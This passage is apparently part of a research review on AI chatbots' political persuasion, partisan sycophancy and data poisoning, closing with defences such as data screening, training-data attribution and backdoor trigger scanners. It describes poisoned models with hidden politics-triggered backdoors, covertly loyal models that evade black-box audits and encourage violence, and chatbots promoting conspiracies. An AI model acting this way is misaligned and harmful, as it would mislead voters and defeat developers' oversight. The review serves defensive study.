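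A chatbot slanted against its user's party can therefore bring the two parties closer together. Chatbots that share their users' politics would move the parties apart, and in the budget task both parties did move further in their own direction after using one. Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that matching chatbots produced "even stronger shifts", but the largest budget changes they report came from mismatched chatbots.

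Some people who said they knew more about AI than the general public were less affected, most clearly in Democrats' opinions on conservative policies. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so something else about these people may have protected them. About 54% of those who used a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. The study measured only immediate effects.

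### Conversations designed to persuade

In December 2025, Science and Nature published larger experiments in which researchers told chatbots to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the Science study, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those who had disagreed with it beforehand moved 15.2 points. Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the Science and Nature studies.

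The chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point overall. More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so a one-sided selection of true facts might serve an attacker as well as falsehoods.

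The study also found that talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. An AI search summary is more like the message than the conversation.

In the Nature study, brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot shifted 3.9 points out of 100 towards Harris, about four times the average effect of political advertisements, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Participants knew the chatbot would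 try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which users of a poisoned chatbot would not.

Both studies measured opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations can also have sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions.

### Search rankings and summaries

Epstein and Robertson's 2015 paper *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (reprinted in Epstein 2023 with testimony to the US Senate) introduced the idea that a search engine could sway voters just by reordering genuine pages. In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people used an imitation search engine to read about an Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Few of them knew the candidates. After searching, 70% of those whose results favoured Gillard chose her, compared with 54% of those with mixed results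 and 33% of those whose results favoured Abbott.

Epstein and Robertson summarise such results with the formula

manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

where "supporters" are the people in the two slanted groups who choose the candidate that their results favour. That number rose from 701 to 961, or 37.1%. As a share of all 1,400 people in those groups, the rise was 19 percentage points. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later study in Epstein's series, describes the 2015 finding as a shift in the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters, which confuses the two measures.

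The effect was much smaller in a real campaign. During India's 2014 election, biased rankings raised support for the favoured candidates by 10.6% among 2,150 undecided voters. That is less than 4 percentage points if the three candidates started with about equal support. Epstein and Robertson also report a figure of 19.8%, but it excludes 56 people from groups that had reacted against the rankings, which makes the effect look larger.

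Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the test on three subjects with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinions about them. Manipulation power was 25.0% on artificial intelligence (a rise of 13 percentage points), 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. Epstein led both studies, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent replication would be. At least two of the three experiments date from 2016, long before AI summaries appeared above search results.

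In all three experiments, the researchers ordered 30 search results across five pages by slant and measured opinions immediately after the search. A propagandist with a few planted pages has far less control over what people see than the researchers did.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits viewed the topic more favourably (d = 0.25) and those who read about harms viewed it less favourably (d = 0.27). The two groups therefore ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

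Only the summaries about harms clearly changed support for policies. Putting a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a small extra effect on attitudes but no detectable extra effect on policy support. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject. This fits the idea that data voids are vulnerable, since readers there also have less knowledge to weigh against a planted claim.

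### Eight weeks of everyday use

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the subject and made sure that people read about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other features of commercial products, and 3,160 registered American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the ordinary version.

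The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and this moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the secret campaign shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

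The secret campaign had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the campaign never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. The researchers estimate that even among people who did receive an argument, views moved by only 0.068 standard deviations.

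Weekly surveys did not clearly show the effect building up. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, another study of biased online content, reports that repeated exposure can produce increasingly large shifts, but brief asides over two months may be too weak and too far apart to do so. Participants rated the slanted chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

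A poisoned chatbot could slant its answers to people's questions without having to raise a subject itself. A smaller test in the same study comes closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either took a favourable view of it or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about half as much as the open argument about basic income. This result is probably the better guide to how a slanted answer affects someone who asks a question, though opinions about social media may be easier to change than opinions about party politics.

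### Belief in false claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether AI can spread false beliefs as easily as it can correct them. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false.

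In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, which had 814 participants, belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the chatbot argued against it. Arguing against the theory was not clearly more effective on average, but it produced more very large changes. In a similar experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants nevertheless rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative and its arguments as stronger, so an operator who watched only user ratings might miss the problem.

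In another conversation straight afterwards, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, and participants' belief in them fell below its starting level. The researchers corrected everyone they had misled, so the experiment does not show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left its ability to debunk theories about the same. Its checkable claims were then rarely false, but it still made false theories somewhat more believable. The instruction also depends on the model's ability to identify false claims. A model that had learned a planted falsehood as fact might repeat it despite the instruction. GPT-5.2, a newer model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory, but such refusals also depend on the model recognising the theory as one.

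Most other experiments of this type have used AI to reduce false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than open argument about basic income had in their own study.

### Hostile posts in a social media feed

The strongest evidence that software can make people dislike the other political side by changing what it shows them comes from social media. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or disregard for democratic rules. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension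 moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added extra ones to other people's. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers liken each shift to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, ranging from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure how long the effects lasted.

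The comparison between a feed and a chatbot is limited. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which 17 were hostile in this sense before the experiment changed anything. They had not asked for these posts, in which real people expressed anger or contempt. A chatbot usually answers one question at a time in a calm tone, and it may not be speaking for either party. A search summary that quoted hostile posts would be more like a feed, but the experiments on summaries tested health advice rather than insults.

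### Conversations that reduced hostility

AI can also make people feel warmer towards the opposing party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the party they opposed. In one of the five studies, Democrats who discussed environmental policy with a "Republican" chatbot for ten minutes rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 degrees out of 100, compared with 17 among Democrats who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot. In another, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose between talking to a real opponent and thinking about their own death for three minutes. Among those who had first discussed immigration with a chatbot playing an opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% in the comparison group.

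The conversations seem to have worked mainly by correcting false impressions. Democrats thought Republicans cared much less about green products than they really did. The chatbot also understated how much Republicans cared, but by less than Democrats did. If an attacker taught a model a caricature more distorted than what users already believed, similar conversations might increase hostility instead. The researchers acknowledge that a caricature could entrench false impressions, but they did not test a deliberately distorted chatbot.

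In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American participants each discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. They separately varied whether the chatbot claimed to belong to the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant. They measured affective polarisation as the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties. This gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations.

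Compared with people whose chatbot shared their party and opinion, those whose chatbot supported the other party but agreed with them on the issue ended with a 5.3-point smaller gap in warmth towards the two parties, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. The gap was also smaller, by 3.1 points, for those whose chatbot supported their own party but disagreed with them, mostly because they felt colder towards their own party. Opinions on the issue hardly changed in both groups, which confirms that dislike can change without persuasion. Every group had a political conversation, so these differences do not show whether a chatbot that shares a person's party and opinion increases hostility.

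In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), discussing politics with an AI partner did not reduce affective polarisation overall, compared with a task without AI. Polarisation fell more when people argued for their existing view than when they argued against it (d = 0.21).

### How long the effects last

Few of these experiments contacted participants again. Those that did suggest that opinions on an issue outlast feelings about the other party.

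| Experiment | Outcome | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion on a policy | 36% to 42% of the effect after a month |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media | 60% after three weeks |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards Republicans | About 11% after a week, not clearly above zero |
| Kim and colleagues | Affective polarisation | No detectable effect after at least four weeks |

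One explanation is that people can remember facts from a conversation, while news and other people soon renew their dislike of a party. If so, an attacker who wanted to make people hostile would have to reach them repeatedly. But the table's two experiments on feelings both tried to reduce hostility, and an increase might not fade as quickly, because news and other people could reinforce it.

### From an instructed slant to a poisoned one

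Readers cannot tell whether a slanted answer came from an instruction or from poisoned training data, so the same words should have the same effect. But the two methods may not produce the same words. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote the conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations. When Yan and colleagues poisoned a model's fine-tuning data, fewer than half of its answers about Biden were negative. An experiment with an instructed chatbot may therefore overstate how a poisoned one would affect the average person who asks about the subject.

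The researchers also paid most participants, which guaranteed they would read the answers. Even Velez and colleagues, who wanted to observe natural behaviour, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Outside an experiment, people may skim an answer or leave after one question. Most exposures were short, and a ten-minute conversation cannot show the effects a trusted chatbot might have if it gave slanted answers for years.

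Slanted political answers also reach only people who ask about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% fell into a broader category that included public policy and social issues. The people who start such conversations are probably more interested in politics than most, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

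## Surveys and models of division across a whole society

A slanted answer can change readers' minds without dividing their society. Suppose two groups of equal size rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. One group averages 30 and the other 70, a gap of 40 points. The table shows how a slanted answer that moves readers' ratings by 4 points affects that gap.

| Who moves | First group | Second group | Gap |
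|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Everyone, upwards | 34 | 74 | 40 |
| Only the first group, upwards | 34 | 70 | 36 |
| Only the second group, upwards | 30 | 74 | 44 |
| Both groups, in opposite directions | 26 | 74 | 48 |
| A quarter of each group, in opposite directions | 29 | 71 | 42 |

A one-sided slant is therefore not automatically divisive, though it might still decide a referendum. In general,

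new gap = 40 + e₂ × m₂ − e₁ × m₁

where e is the share of a group that receives slanted answers and m is how many points those people move, with a minus sign for a move downwards. Untriggered poisoning of one popular chatbot would give both groups similar values of e and m, and the two terms would roughly cancel. The gap grows if the groups use different systems, if a system adapts its answers to each user's politics, or if one group trusts the answers less, perhaps after hearing that the system is biased.

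### Who uses chatbots for news, and which ones

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February and found that 49% used chatbots and 13% used them to get news. Six in ten read AI search summaries, though not necessarily for news. Google turns its summaries off for some news queries, particularly those about breaking stories, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

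The Reuters Institute's international survey found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and that only 1% of people called them their main source. In the United States, weekly use stayed at 6%, Press Gazette reports. Pew's figure of 13% is probably higher because Pew did not ask specifically about weekly use.

If 13% of each group were pushed 4 points away from the other group, the gap in the example would grow from 40 points to about 41. A survey the size of Pew's could not detect that change. Its margins of error are 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats, so any gap between the two is uncertain by about 3 points.

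Weekly use of chatbots for news is higher at the political extremes (16% on the far left and 15% on the far right), which the Reuters Institute attributes partly to greater interest in news. Before the US midterm elections, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported that 9% of undecided voters thought they were likely to ask a chatbot about their choice, compared with 15% of voters backing Democrats and 17% backing Republicans.

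So far, Republicans and Democrats mostly use the same systems. In a Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. The market research firm EMI Research Solutions found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. In a separate EMI question, 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats were familiar with Grok, and 19% of each group were familiar with Claude. Democrats use AI more at work, but *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that this difference disappears after accounting for education, industry and occupation.

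People sort themselves more when they choose between systems directly. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared the output of four AI systems and then picked one. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. The difference between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid for accurate answers. Outside experiments, price, habit and which system comes with a phone probably affect people's choices more than politics does.

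A few chatbots are openly partisan. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Arya, the chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, rated Democrats at 20 out of 100 and Republicans at 70. That 50-point difference is close to the average gap in warmth that Kim and colleagues measured among American partisans. Truth Social's chatbot cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets, yet its answers to two political quizzes were left of centre, so a chatbot's sources are a poor guide to its slant.

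### Answers that depend on the user's politics

The same chatbot may give different answers to different groups of users. Lazovich tested this in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, using the version of ChatGPT-3.5 available in June 2023. Lazovich told the model that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked for information about a politician or news outlet. Each request ran 100 times, and a classifier scored how positive the answers were. Answers about politicians were generally more positive when the politician and the user shared a party. The most positive answer about Donald Trump, written for a Republican, left out his impeachments, while the least positive, written for a Democrat, included them.

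Those two answers are the extremes of a large set, so they exaggerate the usual difference. Lazovich also measured less than the title suggests. The test scored the tone of text and involved no readers, so it cannot show that anyone came to dislike the other party.

Later studies found that models can adapt their answers to a user's politics without an explicit party label. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers put political opinions into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions and then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers followed the politics those opinions implied. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that stated political preferences shifted models' answers more than other details in a user's biography. The gap between answers for liberals and conservatives was nearly twice as large in the most responsive model as in the least. *Political Bias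 Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) kept the policy questions fixed and changed only who was asking. Telling the models that the user was a conservative Republican produced a large shift in their answers.

Timoneda (2026) ran the most realistic test, reported in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, using 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems. The five types of simulated user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each user revealed an opinion through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored each answer about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

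| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average score by kind of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |

The scores for the last three systems cover only the minority of answers that took a side. Google's Gemma never took one. Claude Opus 4.8 took a side in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Auditors who asked each system the question once, with no information about the user, would have missed most of this.

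All six systems freely adapted their answers to the person asking when the subject was pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on politics comes from how developers built them. Five of the six gave firm answers on climate change and Nazism regardless of who asked. Adaptation is therefore strongest where groups already disagree and no answer is settled, which is also where it could divide them most.

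None of these studies poisoned training data. In principle, an attacker could build a backdoor triggered by a user's apparent politics and use one system to push two groups in opposite directions. Such an attack would be hard to notice because testers already expect a system to adapt its answers to the user.

### Trust, and accusations of bias

When groups differ in trust, the same slant can shift their views by different amounts. If the second group in the example accepts the full 4 points and the first only 2, the gap grows to 42. If these amounts are reversed, the gap shrinks to 38.

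The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, with 44% of users and 17% of non-users doing so. In Pew's survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties did not differ meaningfully. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar partisan split in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations. These two polls asked about companies, and someone who distrusts OpenAI may still believe ChatGPT's answer about a housing law.

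Publicity about a chatbot's bias can make its answers less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Participants who saw a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their side were persuaded less. Such a warning would protect people from a planted slant, but it would also make it harder to correct their misconceptions.

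An attacker might therefore gain from being caught. If news broke that somebody had poisoned a popular chatbot against one party, that party's supporters might leave for a chatbot of their own, even if the poisoning had barely changed the answers. Supporters of different parties would then no longer share that source of information. Nobody has tracked users through such a scandal, so it is unclear how many would leave or whether they would come back.

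### What formal models predict

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a formal model, which can show what would follow from its assumptions but not whether they hold. In the model, a ruling elite needs majority support for one of two policies and can pay to change public opinion. The elite's preferred policy may change from one period to the next, and larger shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more.

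In Kunievsky's model, the elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. When support is near 50%, the elite can easily win a majority for whichever policy it wants next. Kunievsky expects AI to make persuasion easier, which in the model brings society to the even split sooner.

A rival changes the calculation, because an evenly split public is also easy for the rival to win over. In the two-period version, today's ruler can protect a policy by moving support at least Δ away from 50%, the distance at which reversing it would cost the rival more than it is worth. If a shift of size x costs k × x², and getting its way is worth H to each elite, then

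Δ = √(H/k)

With H = 1 and k = 25, Δ is 0.2, so 70% support is safe. If k falls to 6.25, the ruler needs 90% support to be safe. If k is below 4, even unanimous support is not safe. This is why the model with two elites can tend towards consensus when persuasion is expensive but moves towards an even split when it is cheap.

Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean distance from unanimity, and his model does not divide the public into parties or groups. If the scores in the opening example are read as percentages of supporters, moving the groups in opposite directions widens the gap between them from 40 to 48 points but leaves total support at 50%, so his measure does not change. His model also describes someone who needs a majority in order to govern. A foreign propagandist does not need one, and so lacks the motive that produces the result.

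Opinion-dynamics models instead track how people influence each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes three classic versions. In the first, people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions until they agree. In the second, they stay attached to their original views. In the third, they listen only to people whose opinions are close enough to their own, which can leave separate clusters of opinion.

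The third version shows how a small push could have a large effect. Suppose everyone in the example holds their group's average opinion and listens to anyone whose opinion is within 42 points of their own. With a gap of 40, the groups influence each other and eventually merge. If a slant widens the gap to 44 before they start talking, they never merge. The same slant would have no lasting effect if people listened to anyone within 60 points. No such cut-off is known in real societies.

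Some researchers now use language models instead of equations to simulate people. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) argues that numerical rules leave out the content and wording of messages. The results so far conflict. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), some simulated networks developed echo chambers, while in another study the agents converged on agreement. Language models may also simulate partisans poorly, since agents told to argue for a viewpoint tend to drift towards the model's own biases.

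Törnberg and colleagues simulated the chatbots' changes as well as the users' choices. They first fine-tuned pairs of identical models on synthetic preference ratings, 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. The copies then chose different answers to between 12% and 41% of 160 new political questions, depending on the model family. Some of that difference is random variation, but how much is unknown because the study had no pairs trained on the same mix of ratings. In all 15 runs, though, the differences were in the expected political direction. Gentler training produced differences on only 3% to 4% of questions.

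They then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four chatbots. Each chatbot's political position z, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), changes by the rule

new z = z + η × (f − z) − λ × z

where f is the average feedback from its users, η is how strongly it learns from them and λ is how strongly the developer pulls it back to the centre. When users cared enough about political fit, small initial differences grew, because each chatbot attracted like-minded people and learned from them. The chatbots' starting and final positions had a correlation of 0.974. In such a market, an attacker who gave one chatbot a slight early lean might influence who used it for a long time. Training all the chatbots on pooled feedback largely prevented the split.

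The simulated users never change their opinions, so the model predicts fragmentation of sources rather than a wider gap between people. The main simulation also sets users' sensitivity to political fit near the top of the range the researchers considered plausible, and some plausible settings produced no growing split.

### Chatbots as a pull towards the middle

The opposing view is that chatbots bring users closer together. In a Financial Times analysis summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, John Burn-Murdoch compared popular chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses. He found that all the chatbots nudged users towards moderate views, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right, so even Grok would moderate a hardline conservative.

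This implies that a chatbot pulls each person part of the way towards its own position, rather than pushing everyone by a fixed amount as in the opening example. If the chatbot stands at 45 and closes a tenth of the distance, the groups move from 30 and 70 to 31.5 and 67.5, and the gap between them falls from 40 to 36. If poisoning moved the chatbot to 60, the groups would move to 33 and 69 instead. Both would be more favourable to the policy than with the clean chatbot, but the gap would still be 36.

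With separate chatbots, or one that adapts, the gap becomes

new gap = (1 − r) × 40 + r × (T₂ − T₁)

where r is the fraction of the distance that people move, and T₁ and T₂ are the positions of the answers each group receives. The gap grows only if the answers are further apart than the groups already are. GPT-5.5's average answers on abortion were at most 3.6 points apart on a ten-point scale, which is probably less than the distance between strong conservatives and strong liberals. DeepSeek's were 8.1 points apart, which may not be. In Törnberg and colleagues' simulation, the pull to the centre would eventually leave a chatbot with a stable audience less extreme than its average user.

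There is some evidence for this kind of pull. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, people who had disagreed with the chatbot moved further than average. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans fact-checking chatbots with a left-wing or right-wing slant. Correct answers raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's slant was opposite to the user's. But incorrect answers also changed people's trust, so a shared source can spread a planted error across party lines as easily as a correction.

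A chatbot also needs both sides to keep using it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports a survey of whether people on both sides approved of AI answers. By default, every model except Grok got more approval from liberals on average, but the researchers conclude that developers could build models that people who disagree would still trust.

Existing data cannot show which of the two views is right. AI companies could publish how much their chatbots' answers on contested subjects differ between left-wing and right-wing users, so that researchers could compare that difference with the gap in opinion surveys. Testing how the answers affect people would take a long experiment that randomly gave some members of both parties the same chatbot and others one that matched their politics. It would have to measure warmth towards the other party and knowledge of shared facts as well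 as policy opinions.

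## Tests that look for poison in the data and in the model

A company that trains a model can look for poison in the training data and the model's weights, which outside auditors can rarely examine. Screening the data can stop poison before training begins. After training, testers have to find the poison in the model, often without knowing what it does.

### Screening the data

The simplest screen is a list of sources to exclude. If a developer blocks the Pravda network's addresses, nothing is collected from those sites, but copies of their content on other sites can still enter the training set. Source lists are less useful for fine-tuning data because, as Fu and colleagues point out, a model's owner usually doesn't have a full record of where the preference ratings came from.

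Developers also remove duplicates. Software typically breaks each document into short sequences of words and discards any document that shares most of its sequences with one already kept. This would cut a network of reposted articles to roughly one copy of each, but it misses a claim that appears in many different wordings.

Text matching is similar, but it compares the data with a collection of known propaganda. A developer could use it before training to find reposts that source lists miss, much as Waight and colleagues searched a published training set for state-coordinated text. But it finds only wording already in the collection, and it can flag articles that quote propaganda to rebut it.

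Anomaly scores do not require a collection of known propaganda. One method flags examples containing words that are much more common in the suspect dataset than in an ordinary one. Another has a language model read the examples and flag anything suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested both on fine-tuning data with a conventional backdoor, and each caught every example that contained the out-of-place trigger word. But on a clean dataset, the word-frequency method wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the language model 7.8%. In a dataset the size of Alpaca, somebody would have to check about 4,000 harmless examples at the 7.8% rate.

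Screening the data misses some poison. Draganov and colleagues found that a covert liking for a political target survived eleven data-level defences, although audits of the trained model sometimes detected it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data that had passed safety screening could still make a small model misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers would not want.

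### What a flag is worth

Most datasets are presumably clean, so even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 dataset in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a test catches 90% of poisoned datasets and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 datasets, it would flag about 50 of the 999 clean ones and probably the poisoned one. That makes about 51 flags, of which about one is real. In general,

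P(poisoned | flag) = (c × p) / (c × p + w × (1 − p))

where p is the share of datasets that are poisoned, c is the share of those that the test catches, and w is the share of clean datasets that it wrongly flags. In the example, a flagged dataset has a 1.8% chance of being poisoned.

Catching every poisoned dataset would raise that figure only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, but a developer would have to try the test on thousands of clean datasets to be confident that the rate was that low. A second test with the same accuracy would also help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Only about three of the 51 datasets would then fail both tests, probably including the poisoned one.

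The same arithmetic applies to individual training examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be covertly loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. To test whether screening could find the poisoned data, they had a language model rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. At a poison rate of 12.5%, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the top rating was poisoned.

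Lamerton and Roger conclude that such monitoring works even at low poison rates, but their 3.125% is about 30 times the 0.1% that many pretraining experiments use. Their samples suggest the screen catches roughly 40% of poisoned conversations and wrongly flags about 2% of clean ones. If those rates held when 0.1% of conversations were poisoned, about one in 50 flagged conversations would be poisoned. The planted conversations also encouraged violence, which is much easier to notice than a slightly unfair answer about tax policy.

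### Tracing an answer back to documents

If a model already gives a suspicious answer, its developer can work backwards to the training data. Ideally, they would measure each document's influence as

influence = log P(answer, trained with the document) − log P(answer, trained without it)

A positive value means the document made the answer more likely. Measuring the value exactly would require retraining the model once for every document, so researchers use approximations.

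*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes two copies of the model and trains one to give a particular answer more readily and the other to give it less readily. It then measures how well each copy predicts each training document. The documents on which the two copies differ most are the most likely sources of the answer. The paper reports that its results agreed closely with those from models retrained from scratch. The method can trace style as well as facts, which is useful because a slant may be in the tone.

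*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) scores the influence of individual words as well as whole documents, which could help a developer find a planted sentence in a long article. Its tests included fine-tuning data with backdoors and false facts.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that relying on one kind of attribution method may give an incomplete picture of which training data mattered, and warns that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. That would be a serious problem in a public dispute over who had slanted a chatbot.

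Tracing probably also works best when a few documents are responsible. If 10,000 articles each push the answer slightly in one direction, none of them will stand out. Even a long list of influential articles would not show whether anyone had planted them.

### Reconstructing a hidden trigger

Ordinary tests can miss poisoning that takes effect only when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, Fu and colleagues' poisoned Llama-2-7B and a clean model differed by only 1.4 percentage points in how often they mentioned Donald Trump.

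Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from an open model's weights. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first extracts fragments of memorised text and picks out suspicious strings. It then tests each string for two signs of a trigger: the model focuses on the string almost regardless of the rest of the question, and its answers become unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not always need to find the exact one.

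The tester doesn't need to know in advance what the trigger is or what it does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. At that rate, scanning a public library of 1,000 models, one of them poisoned, would produce about 200 false alarms.

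The scanner was less reliable when the planted behaviour varied from answer to answer. It recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. A political slant would also vary this way, but Microsoft did not report testing one.

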